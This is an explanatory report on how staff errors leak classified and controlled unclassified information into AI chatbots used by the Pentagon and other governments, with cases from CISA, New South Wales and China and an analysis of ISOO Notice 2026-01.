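# Human error as a security risk when governments and armed forces use AI

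## Secret and sensitive information, and the AI tools that defence staff use

Governments and armed forces hold information that could harm them if it reached the wrong people. They protect it with rules about who may read it and which computer systems may hold it. These rules depend on staff to follow them, and staff make mistakes. Long before chatbots existed, people e-mailed secret documents to the wrong address or copied them to a home computer.

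AI tools give staff more chances to make such mistakes. Employees of defence and other ministries now type questions into chatbots, upload documents for software to summarise, and have AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) work through files. Each time, they copy information and may not know where the copy goes or who can read it. Human error here covers slips, wrong judgements and shortcuts that staff knowingly take to get their work done, but not espionage.

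Most of the public record comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense has made commercial chatbots available to about three million people since December 2025. President Trump rebranded it the Department of War by executive order in 2025, but an official change of name takes an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Officials and journalists use both names.

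### Classified information, need to know and CUI

Classified information is information whose disclosure would damage national security. The United States sorts it into three levels by expected harm. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, the disclosure of Confidential information could cause damage to national security, that of Secret information serious damage, and that of Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. An official with "original classification authority" first decides whether to classify a piece of information. Anyone who later quotes, paraphrases or summarises it must carry over the marking, so a summary that repeats Secret facts is itself Secret, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Officials can also classify a compilation of items that are harmless individually but revealing together, which security staff call aggregation.

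A clearance is the government's finding that a person can be trusted with information up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, cleared people may see particular information at that level only if their work requires it, so an officer with a Top Secret clearance who plans fuel deliveries has no right to read the file on an agent abroad.

Military Times describes controlled unclassified information (CUI) as sensitive government information that is not classified but still requires specific safeguards. It includes personnel records, procurement documents, law-enforcement files and export-controlled technical drawings, and most defence office workers handle some of it every week. People need a lawful government purpose to read CUI, but they don't need a security clearance.

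All of this assumes that the markings are right, and Pentagon leaders doubt it. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools and complained of "incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems". ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* also covers an August notice in which the Air Force wrote that hundreds of officials with original classification authority rely on outdated programs, with high error rates and frequent overclassification. The Air Force was asking industry for a replacement, so it had reason to make the existing process look bad. Still, staff deciding whether they may put a paragraph into a chatbot often start from a label that is wrong or too cautious to be taken seriously.

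### Separate networks, accreditation and Impact Levels

Armed forces run a different computer network for each broad level of sensitivity. The US military uses NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for information up to Secret, and JWICS for Top Secret intelligence. The networks do not connect freely to each other, and moving a file from a higher network to a lower one requires an authorised person and a check of the contents. This separation limits the damage from failures. An attacker who breaks into an unclassified computer through the internet finds no Secret files there, and a wrongly set permission on SIPRNet exposes a file only to people who already hold a Secret clearance. The separation also slows work, since a planner may need two or three terminals to write one document.

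Before a system goes onto one of these networks, an official has to accredit it, which means formally deciding, on the evidence of security tests, that it may process information up to a stated sensitivity. The decision covers one system in one configuration. It does not show that the system's answers are correct, and it cannot guarantee what users will enter.

The Defense Department expresses the result for cloud services as an Impact Level. IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, IL4 covers CUI, and IL5 covers CUI that needs stronger protection. Vincent calls IL5 the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. IL6 covers information up to Secret. Above that, officials refer to IL7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

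Getting a commercial chatbot through this process takes months. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a version of ChatGPT fit for CUI began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to go live in early July. It went live on 31 August. According to Military Times, a former defence official told Defense One that preparing such models for military use involves security testing with the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency.

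### What a chatbot does with a prompt

When a logistics officer uploads a maintenance report to a chatbot and asks for a summary, her browser sends the question and the file over an encrypted connection to servers run by the provider or by a cloud company working for it. The application there adds its standing instructions and, because a language model keeps no memory between requests, the earlier turns of the conversation. Anything she pasted by mistake may therefore be sent to the model again with every later question in the same chat. For security purposes, the prompt is everything the user sends, including pasted text and uploaded files.

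Many tools also perform retrieval, which means that before the model answers, the software searches stored documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The officer's one-line question can therefore lead the software to give the model passages from documents she has never opened. When the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, its portal for AI tools, it advertised retrieval from documents and "grounding" in Google Search. In June 2026 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office began moving the search functions of GAMECHANGER, a tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into the portal (CDAO, 2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, the office's second-ranking official, told a conference on 20 October that "you are going to share your data, you're going to expose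 your data".

The model then breaks the text into short fragments, turns them into numbers and computes a reply one fragment at a time. Encryption protects the report on its way to the server and on the disk, but an ordinary service has to decrypt it for this step, so the provider's machines hold it in readable form at least briefly. The reply goes back to the officer's screen. If the report was CUI, the summary probably is too.

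After an exchange, the service stores some or all of it. Retention covers how long and where prompts, files and answers are kept, and who keeps them. Copies may sit in the user's chat history, in server logs, in backups and in files that the provider's staff review for abuse. GenAI.mil keeps persistent chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). This is convenient for users, but it also means that a mistake stays on the system after they close the window. Pressing delete does not always remove the data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

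Some services also use stored conversations to train later models. Consumer chatbots often do so unless the user opts out, while business and government contracts usually prohibit it. A model can memorise fragments of its training text and reproduce them to strangers, and nobody can cleanly delete one document from a finished model.

Google Cloud (2025) stated that the department's data on GenAI.mil "is never used to train Google's public models". Military Times reported OpenAI as saying that the data stays isolated within the government environment and does not go into training its "public or commercial models". Neither statement rules out training a separate model for the military alone. Such a model may be harmless, or even useful, but it could reveal one office's inputs to another office that has no need to know them.

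A spill occurs when someone puts protected information on a system that is not authorised to hold it, whether or not an outsider ever sees it. If the officer pastes a Secret paragraph into a chatbot accredited only for CUI, she has caused a spill, even if the provider never trains on the text. Pasting the same paragraph into a chatbot on SIPRNet that is accredited for Secret information is not a spill. An approved tool is one that the organisation has accredited for stated kinds of information. A public tool is open to anyone and runs outside the organisation's control, and putting CUI into one is also a spill.

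### GenAI.mil and its predecessors

The US military had chatbots before GenAI.mil. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from the special-operations advocacy group SOAA, reports that the Air Force's NIPRGPT handled unclassified information and had about 700,000 users, but that the Army blocked it in April 2025 over "cybersecurity and data governance". The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025. The Army's CamoGPT has no web access but can process Secret information on SIPRNet, and as of January 2026 the department planned to keep it.

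GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Defense Department certified the portal's tools for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5) and opened them to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in a memo that day to "log in, learn" the platform and build it into their daily work immediately (Arroyo 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Users complained that month that they had received no training. In January the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory platform for generative AI with CUI and gave its commands until 30 April to switch. On 31 August the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, both accredited at IL5.

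Staff use these tools for paperwork, some of it substantial. The department told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. It said the job normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Users had also built 100,000 agents on the platform by late April, according to SOAA, and "hundreds of thousands" by the end of June, according to CDAO.

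Officials' figures for the number of users rise steeply, but they do not all measure the same thing. The department counted more than one million unique users two months after launch (War Department, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and 1.3 million by May. On 12 June Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). The December figure is hard to reconcile with NIPRGPT's 700,000 users, unless Michael was counting active users and the 700,000 included everyone who had ever signed up.

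The daily figure also looks too high. Two weeks later, CDAO said just over 1.6 million people had *ever* used the platform. In May, CDO Magazine reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, which is about 44 each over five and a half months, or roughly one every four days. Many of those users had joined late, so the true rate is somewhat higher, but not high enough for nearly all of them to be using it daily.

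By 31 August the department had counted more than 1.7 million unique users. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the newest figure, again from a senior Pentagon official. Even on the cautious readings, well over a million people with access to CUI have a chatbot on their work computers, and many of them also handle classified information.

Britain's best-known comparable effort was a civilian trial, far smaller than GenAI.mil. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, about 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The government evaluated the trial and wrote it up the following June. Copilot can draw on any mail and documents the user's account can open, so in Britain it could retrieve information from live office files from the first day.

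### AI on the classified networks

Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the main commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Staff used it through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence data and supports targeting. Anthropic then refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge ruled against that designation in August 2026, but a second case was still before the appeals court in Washington in September.

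On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight other companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. Breaking Defense noted that some of the contracts were unfinished and that the department did not say when the AI would be available. Two months later, the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) still described the deployments as plans.

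In September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, that the Maven work had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Michael had good reason to present the switch as painless, but his remarks are good evidence that models from OpenAI and xAI are now in classified use. They don't show which models run at which classification level, or what the other companies have delivered.

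Staff can therefore find the same brand of chatbot in three places. A planner may have ChatGPT on a phone at home, ChatGPT Mil on the unclassified desktop, and an OpenAI model inside Maven on a classified terminal. The Department of War presents the similarity as an advantage, promising "a familiar commercial experience" in its release on ChatGPT Mil. But the rules for the three are completely different, and a familiar screen does little to remind the planner which rules apply.

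### The protections around an approved tool

An approved tool such as GenAI.mil has several protections. The accredited boundary keeps prompts, files and stored chats on machines that the department has tested and accepted for that kind of information. Access control admits only people with a valid government identity and should limit each of them to the files they may open. Contract terms restrict what the supplier may do with the data, especially whether it may train models on it. Model refusals block some harmful requests. They are among the safeguards "at the model and platform level" that OpenAI has described, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. Monitoring gives security staff a record of what users did, and everyone who logs on to a Defense Department computer consents to it through an on-screen banner.

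## How a user's mistake gets past the protections of an AI system

The protections around an approved AI tool mainly guard against outsiders trying to get in, colleagues without permission, and suppliers that might reuse the data. They depend on the user to put the right information into the right tool. When the user gets that wrong, most of them keep working normally, but they are protecting information in a place where it should never have been. An organisation therefore first needs to work out which mistakes its staff can make and which protection each mistake gets past.

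### Slips, wrong judgements and rule-breaking

The usual way of sorting human failures comes from the psychologist James Reason, who separated failures to carry out a plan from failures of the plan itself. *What do family physicians consider an error?* reports that Reason linked slips to lapses of attention and used "mistake" for following a wrong plan. He also distinguished errors from violations, in which people knowingly break a rule. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same scheme to advise employers because each kind of failure needs a different remedy.

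Suppose a planner means to paste a press release into a public chatbot but instead pastes a paragraph of controlled unclassified information (CUI) that was still on her clipboard. She knew the rule and wanted to follow it, so this is a slip. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), slips happen in familiar tasks done without much thought, and training cannot eliminate them. Better design can make slips rarer and limit the harm from those that still happen.

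A user who makes a wrong judgement does what he meant to do, but on a false belief. For example, an intelligence officer might delete the names and places from a Secret paragraph and enter the rest into GenAI.mil, believing that what remains is unclassified. HSE finds that people make such errors when a task is new or they have not been trained for it, and that they often fall back on a rule remembered from a similar situation. One such rule is "It needs my government ID, so it is secure", which works well enough for CUI but fails for anything Secret. Training does help prevent errors of this kind.

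Some users knowingly break the rules. A contracting officer may know that public chatbots are off limits but still use his own account at home because he has forty pages to summarise by morning. HSE describes such shortcuts as usually well-meaning and rarely malicious, and traces many of them to badly designed equipment or unworkable rules. Reminding the officer of the rule will achieve little because he already knows it, but giving him an approved tool that can handle forty pages might stop him from breaking it.

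In all three cases, security staff who check the log see the same thing, protected text in the wrong system. HSE warns that investigators often mistake errors caused by poor training for deliberate violations, and that some failures do not fit a single category. An organisation that misjudges the cause may discipline someone it never trained, or send a careful employee on a course because she accidentally pasted the wrong paragraph.

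### A CUI file in a public chatbot

Take the logistics officer with her maintenance report again. The report is CUI, and this time she uses a public chatbot.

A user's computer lets her open a file because she needs it for her work. Access control doesn't limit what she then does with the contents. A Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) marking on the file is meant to prevent misuse, but it works only if she notices it, knows what it prohibits and takes it seriously. At this stage, only she or a colleague who can see her screen can catch a mistake.

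She then opens the chatbot's website. Her organisation can stop the mistake here by blocking the site, but the block works only if she is using an office computer and nobody has granted her an exception. It has no effect if she photographs the screen with her phone, or sends the report to a private e-mail address and uploads it that evening.

When a user attaches a file, a data-loss filter may read it before it leaves, which is the organisation's last chance to keep it inside. The filter needs something to recognise, such as the file's marking or a list of part numbers in a known format, and it works only on machines where the organisation has installed it. An analyst may read its alerts, but possibly hours later.

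Encryption then protects the report in transit, but not from the recipient she chose. The chatbot provider holds the key at the other end, so it can read the file even though she should not have sent it there. Encryption can also hide the error from her own security staff, unless the organisation decrypts outgoing traffic to inspect it.

No official has accredited the provider's servers for controlled unclassified information, and only the consumer terms the user accepted at sign-up apply, including those on model training. Employees who review conversations for abuse are not looking for American maintenance data and would have little reason to act if they saw it.

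Finally, she copies the summary into a briefing. The summary has no marking unless she adds one, so the next reader may take it for ordinary text and paste it somewhere else. She might now realise what she has done. If she used her own phone, probably no one will find out unless she reports it to the security office.

### A Secret paragraph in an IL5 chatbot

Network separation makes it hard to paste Secret text into GenAI.mil, whose IL5 tools run on the unclassified side. But it is designed for information that travels as files, over cables or on disks, so a planner can still read a Secret paragraph on one terminal and type the gist of it into another from memory. A planner who has worked on the same operation for months may not even remember which terminal she learned a fact from.

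The user logs in with her government account, and the portal confirms her identity. It would let her in even if it checked her clearance, since she is cleared for Secret. These checks cover only the person, so they miss a mistake in the text.

A data-loss filter has less to detect here than in the case of the CUI file, because the original paragraph had a Secret marking and the retyped version has none. If she paraphrased it, comparing the text with the source document will fail too. Only someone who already knows the fact, and knows that it is Secret, could spot it on the screen.

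Encryption and isolation then work as designed, but they protect an environment that the department approved only for CUI. Some of its administrators may lack a Secret clearance, as may anyone with whom the planner shares the chat. Isolation keeps outsiders away from the paragraph, but it does not stop insiders who are authorized to use the system and are not cleared to read Secret information. Encrypting the stored copy changes little, because the service decrypts it whenever the planner or anyone else with access opens the conversation.

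The paragraph stays in the planner's chat history until somebody acts, and the monitoring record helps security staff only once they have a reason to check it. Without a tip, a reviewer would find the error only by reading her conversation among millions, and would also need a Secret clearance and knowledge of the subject. The person most likely to report the error is the planner herself, or a colleague who reads the resulting document and recognises a detail.

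### Why the model does not refuse

A model's refusals work on requests that are recognizable from their wording, such as a question about making nerve gas. They can miss classified information because its classification depends on an official's decision, recorded in a guide that the public often cannot read. For example, the sentence "The exercise begins on 14 March" could come from a press release or from a Secret order.

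The supplier cannot easily fix this by training the model on a list of Secret facts, because the list would itself be Secret. The trained model probably would be too, and then it could not run on an IL5 system. A model can react to a visible marking, but declassified documents and spy novels also contain the word "Secret". A model that refused all such text would reject much legitimate work and still accept the retyped paragraph, which has no marking.

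Even a model that refused every prompt containing sensitive information could not prevent a spill, because it receives a prompt only after the text has reached the provider's servers. Its refusal could at best warn the user. Keeping the text from leaving requires a check on the user's computer or at the edge of her network.

A normal answer may also do some harm. If the planner half suspected that the paragraph was too sensitive for the chatbot, she could easily take a summary of it as a sign that the tool was meant for such material.

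### The acting director of CISA and public ChatGPT

The best-documented American case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, who became acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in May 2025. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps defend the government's networks. DHS blocked ChatGPT for its other employees at the time. According to Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026), Gottumukkala asked for and received special permission to use it from CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer soon after he arrived.

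Four DHS officials told Politico that he then uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. The CUI system was meant to replace that marking, an older label for sensitive unclassified material. None of the files was classified. CISA's security sensors flagged the uploads in August, with several warnings in the first week alone, according to one official. The warnings evidently did not block the files.

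Senior DHS officials then internally reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security. Gottumukkala went through the material with them. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, also took part, each according to one official. In August Gottumukkala also met CISA's own chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel to discuss how to handle such files properly. DHS policy requires security officials to investigate the cause and effect of such an exposure and decide whether discipline is appropriate, which can range from retraining to the loss of a clearance. Politico could not establish what the review concluded.

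CISA answered that he "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". Its spokeswoman added that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception the agency had given some employees. *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives* reports a similar statement about the exception. In the passages Politico printed, CISA does not deny that he uploaded the files, but its dates differ from the officials'. Either the sensors raised the August warnings weeks after the uploads, or one side has the dates wrong.

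The core of the story looks solid, because the four officials agreed on the uploads and the markings, and CISA confirmed that its chief had permission and used the tool. Both sides still had reasons to shade their accounts. CISA was defending its leader, and the officials, who spoke anonymously for fear of retribution, were describing a chief at odds with his staff. At least six career employees had gone on leave after he failed a polygraph test that DHS called "unsanctioned", and he had tried to remove Costello the week before the story appeared.

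It is much less clear what happened to the files inside ChatGPT. Politico wrote that OpenAI can use material from the public version to help answer other users. For a consumer account, this depends on the account's settings, and CISA has not explained what the "DHS controls" were. DHS has configured its own chatbot, DHSChat, to keep questions and documents on federal networks. A tool like that would have kept the contracting files within government.

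On 5 February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions and asked for answers by 19 February. Grassley (2026) asked whether the report was accurate, why the acting director had needed the public version, and what guidance he had received on using it. He requested copies of every uploaded document and an unredacted copy of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files, and whether Gottumukkala was still using public ChatGPT for official business.

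CISA does not appear to have published a reply to Grassley's February letter. When Grassley (2026) wrote to the next acting director, Nick Andersen, on 11 June, he recalled that letter but mentioned no answer, and he still referred to "allegations" that the previous director "may have exposed" sensitive information. He would probably have worded this differently if he had received the documents he asked for, although the agency may have replied in private.

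By then DHS had moved Gottumukkala from the post to its headquarters, where he became director of strategic implementation in late February, and a senior official had praised his "remarkable job in a thankless task", according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The department did not link the move to ChatGPT, and Axios reported it alongside wider doubts about his qualifications. DHS also reassigned Costello, whose office had handled the request for access.

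The missing records make it hard to say what kind of failure led Gottumukkala to upload files marked "for official use only" to ChatGPT. His exception covered the tool, but whether it covered such files depends on the guidance that Grassley asked to see. If the guidance did not mention them, he may have believed in good faith that he was allowed to upload his working papers, which would be a wrong judgement. If it excluded them, he either broke a rule or attached the files by a slip, though repeated warnings within one week make a slip less likely. In either case, the exception had already switched off the block that would have stopped an ordinary employee, leaving only the sensors in place.

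Within months, CISA had another exposure that did not involve AI. Grassley's June letter cites press reports that a contractor's employee kept passwords and cloud keys for CISA systems in a public folder named "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a website for sharing software code. The name suggests that the employee thought the folder was private. CISA could replace the keys, although some reportedly stayed valid for 48 hours after the folder went offline. An organisation cannot cancel the contents of a contract file in the same way after sending it to a chatbot.

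### Uploads in Australia and warnings in China

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, a tool the authority had not approved. The spreadsheet had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows, and came from the Resilient Homes Program for homeowners in the state's Northern Rivers region. The authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* counts 2,031 people affected. The upload included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive health information, but no passport, tax or driving-licence numbers.

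The public heard about the upload almost seven months later. GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025) dates the announcement to the long weekend before 7 October. In its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the NSW Reconstruction Authority still gave a figure of up to 3,000 people and explained that it had to review every row to find out whom to notify. The agency did not say in either statement when it first learned of the upload, so the delay may include months in which nobody had noticed it.

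The authority assured applicants that its internal security systems remained secure. That is probably true, but the applicants' records had already left those systems. A person with legitimate access had exported them from a protected system into a spreadsheet, where the system's controls no longer applied, and then sent the spreadsheet out. The authority later limited manual downloads from its grants software, which suggests that it regarded the export as part of the problem.

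The authority has also reported no evidence that the data is public or that a third party has obtained it, although its own page describes ChatGPT as a third-party platform. Its monitoring covers the internet and the dark web, where stolen data is often offered for sale, but cannot detect who has read a copy on a provider's servers. Its judgement that the risk of misuse is low seems reasonable, but not finding the spreadsheet on the dark web is only weak evidence for it.

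Neither statement gives the worker's reasons. The worker may not have known that using the tool broke a rule, because the agency issued clear guidance on unapproved AI platforms only after the breach. An independent review also found weaknesses in the authority's governance, training and data security. Using an unauthorised tool can therefore look like rule-breaking when it was a mistake, a confusion that HSE warns investigators about.

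In October 2024, China's Ministry of State Security, which runs counter-espionage, warned that AI tools can store and leak what people type, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024). The ministry also said that an AI tool may infer sensitive information from data about people who work on confidential matters. Through this kind of aggregation, an engineer could reveal a project without uploading a document, just by asking innocent questions about travel, suppliers and a particular alloy over a month. No classification marking would warn her, because no single question would need one.

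The ministry returned to the subject in June 2026, warning about "AI relay stations", services that offer access to several language models through one gateway. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) describes the warning as a sign that Beijing is widening its attention from AI developers to the companies between them and their users. Such a gateway ordinarily has to handle the prompt in readable form to pass it on, so encryption does not hide the prompt from the gateway company, as the user may think it does. A user may have read the model maker's privacy terms carefully and know nothing about that company.

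In the ministry's most concrete example, a government employee used an internet-based app, for convenience, to scan confidential meeting minutes. The employee saw the app as a scanner, but it also copied the scans automatically to a cloud account outside the government's control. Attackers later guessed their way into the account and obtained 127 classified documents from three years of scanning, according to Global Times (2025). The ministry does not name the employee or the office, and Global Times is a state newspaper, so outsiders cannot check the story. The mechanism is credible, though, and applies directly to chatbots that keep a history.

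The table sets out the main mistakes, the protection that each defeats and the checks that may still catch it.

| Mistake | Usual kind of failure | Protection defeated | Remaining check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting or attaching the wrong item in a public chatbot | Slip | Access control on the file; encryption in transit | Site block; data-loss filter; the user, if she notices |
| Uploading CUI under an exception that covers only the tool | Wrong judgement | Site block | Data-loss filter; staff who read its alerts |
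| Using a personal phone or account for CUI | Rule-breaking | Site block, filter and monitoring on office computers | Colleagues; the user's own report |
| Exporting many records and uploading the whole file | Rule-breaking or wrong judgement | The source system's access controls | Limits on downloads; site block; data-loss filter |
| Retyping Secret information in an IL5 chatbot | Wrong judgement, sometimes a slip | Network separation; isolation of the tool; model refusals | A cleared reader who knows the subject; the user's own report |
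| Revealing a secret through many harmless questions | Wrong judgement | Markings; filters that inspect one prompt at a time | A reviewer who reads the whole history |
| Reaching a model through an unknown gateway | Wrong judgement | Encryption in transit; the model maker's privacy terms | Site block; review of the services that staff use |

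## Deciding which information may go into which AI tool

Users make most of these mistakes at the moment they decide that a text may go into a tool. They usually decide alone and within seconds, using rules that several offices wrote for different purposes. In order, a user has to answer five questions:

1. What exactly would go into the tool?
2. How has the owner of the information marked it?
3. For which information has the organisation accredited the tool?
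4. Does the text include anything that the organisation bars from the tool by category, such as health records?
5. What would the text reveal in combination with what the tool already holds?

The order matters. A user who starts with the tool, notices its official login and stops there has checked the accreditation and nothing else.

### The text and its marking

People rarely enter a document into an AI tool in the form its author marked. They paste three paragraphs, or upload a spreadsheet, forgetting that its second sheet lists home addresses. In its guide to personal information, the Department of the Navy tells staff to check every tab of a spreadsheet before e-mailing it. An upload to a chatbot deserves the same check, because it includes any sheets the user never opened.

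American classified documents have a classification marking on each paragraph as well as on the whole document. An unclassified paragraph in a Secret report begins with "(U)", and a planner may in principle use it on an unclassified system once someone has moved it there through an authorised transfer. Meeting notes, e-mail threads and remembered facts often have no labels, and a planner cannot tell from a missing label whether the content is classified.

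The Department of the Interior (2026) makes users responsible for judging how sensitive their data is, "based on document markings or by seeking appropriate guidance". It refers questions about the tool to bureau leadership, who can establish the "trust boundary" in which the tool runs, meaning the systems that the department trusts with sensitive data. This split is reasonable because users know their documents better than a central office does, but can't tell from a web page where a tool's servers are. The weak point is the advice to seek guidance, since users may not wait a day for a security officer's reply when a chatbot can summarize the document in seconds.

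The rules on what information users may enter can differ between deployments of the same product. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made ChatGPT available across all its divisions, but its privacy assessment says users may not enter controlled unclassified information (CUI), personal and health data, procurement-sensitive information or internal deliberations. Users may enter CUI into ChatGPT Mil, which is available on GenAI.mil.

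### ISOO Notice 2026-01

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, oversees how federal agencies protect classified information and CUI. On 30 March 2026 it issued Notice 2026-01, a government-wide notice on putting either into AI tools (ISOO, 2026). ISOO reminded agencies that the existing regulations also apply to AI systems and added a prohibition in paragraph 7, but it created no new category of protected information.

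Under that paragraph, agency staff may not enter classified information or CUI into an AI system, such as a public chatbot, that is "Internet-enabled", connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or otherwise connects to environments without the necessary protection.

ISOO drafted the last part carelessly. Read literally, it bars staff from systems connected to environments that lack accreditation for classified information or "that meet the standards for protection of CUI". ISOO must have meant environments that fail to meet the CUI standards. Most readers will work that out, but a rule that staff have to correct for themselves is a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

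In paragraph 8, ISOO advises agencies to involve the chief information officer, the chief information security officer, the CUI programme manager, classification staff and IT staff when deciding whether a system may take protected information. This mix is sensible because the technical officials can find out where a prompt goes and the classification staff know what an opponent could learn from it. But ISOO left out the privacy officer and anyone who would use the tool. It told agencies to write their decisions into their policies on classified information and CUI, and reminded them to budget for the rest of the move to the CUI system. Some offices evidently still use the older labels, more than fifteen years after President Obama ordered their replacement.

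Paragraph 9 describes three types of AI system to help these officials:

- An **open** system takes in new data from users and its surroundings, and may change its behaviour as a result. ISOO's examples include chatbots that learn from what users type, and self-driving cars.
- A **closed** system keeps the same model and behaviour until its developers or administrators change them, and works only from data available when they built or deployed it.
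- An **asymmetric**, or one-way open, system takes in outside information such as web pages, but keeps what the user enters inside her session or inside a boundary that the administrator has set.

The direction in which information flows is the part of ISOO's scheme that matters most for security. ISOO also describes closed systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input produces the same output, and gives pre-trained models as an example. But most chatbots pick their words partly at random, even when nobody has updated the model for a year, and this randomness doesn't affect whether a prompt leaks.

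The one-way type also offers two very different levels of protection, depending on where the boundary lies. If the boundary is the planner's session, only she can see her prompt, but if it surrounds the whole platform, colleagues without a need to know may see it too.

### Paragraph 7 and tools that search the web

GenAI.mil best fits the one-way description, which makes it a hard case for paragraph 7. The Defense Department has accredited the platform for CUI, but the Marine Corps's *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) lists "secure web grounding", a form of web retrieval, among the platform's functions.

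Read literally, paragraph 7 bars CUI from the platform, because the platform can search the web, which makes it Internet-enabled, and commercial companies supply its models and cloud services. The department could reply that it controls those services through contracts and accreditation. That would address the wording on outside infrastructure but not the term "Internet-enabled", which ISOO did not qualify.

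A more lenient reading relies on the word "otherwise". On this reading, internet access and outside infrastructure are examples of a connection to an unprotected environment, and a system fails only if the connection exposes what users enter. This fits the rest of the notice better, because ISOO describes one-way open systems as common "in regulated deployments" and as better at protecting users' information. It would have had little reason to do so if it wanted to keep CUI out of all of them.

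The Navy seems either to have adopted the lenient reading or never to have considered the strict one. Military Times reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) that the Navy's guidance still authorised CUI on GenAI.mil on 31 August, five months after the notice. ISOO still lists Notice 2026-01 as current. No notice it published later in 2026 has "artificial intelligence" in its title, although one bans apps that generate combinations for locks on classified material.

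Even the lenient reading fails if the search sends out sensitive information. Suppose the logistics officer asks GenAI.mil for a substitute for a cracked valve described in her CUI report. If the software builds its web query from her prompt, the part number and the fault may reach an outside search engine. The tool would then be sending information to the web as well as receiving it, whatever level the department had accredited it for. The officer cannot see on her screen how the software builds its queries, but the officials listed in paragraph 8 can find out.

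### Personal data in a tool accredited for CUI

On 21 January 2026 the Marine Corps approved all Marines, civilian staff and contractors on government equipment to use GenAI.mil with controlled unclassified information (CUI), but not with classified information, protected health information or personally identifiable information. A week later the Navy Department set the same limits on personal and health data in a memo, according to *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026). The Navy planned to update the memo twice a year, so users may have to relearn the limits after each update.

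These rules invite error because much personal data is itself CUI. The Navy's guide tells staff to mark all documents that contain personal information "CUI PRVCY" (short for privacy). A petty officer with a sick-leave roster marked this way can read, correctly, both that GenAI.mil accepts CUI and that it does not accept personal data. The "CUI" in the marking suggests that he may enter the roster, and he will decide correctly only if he knows that "PRVCY" overrides that apparent permission.

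Summaries for users make this easier to miss. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, lists the approved data as "CUI only" and puts the exceptions on the next line. The Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, described the portal's version of Gemini as "cleared for Impact Level 5 use, including controlled unclassified information". Someone who remembers only that phrase will assume they may enter the roster.

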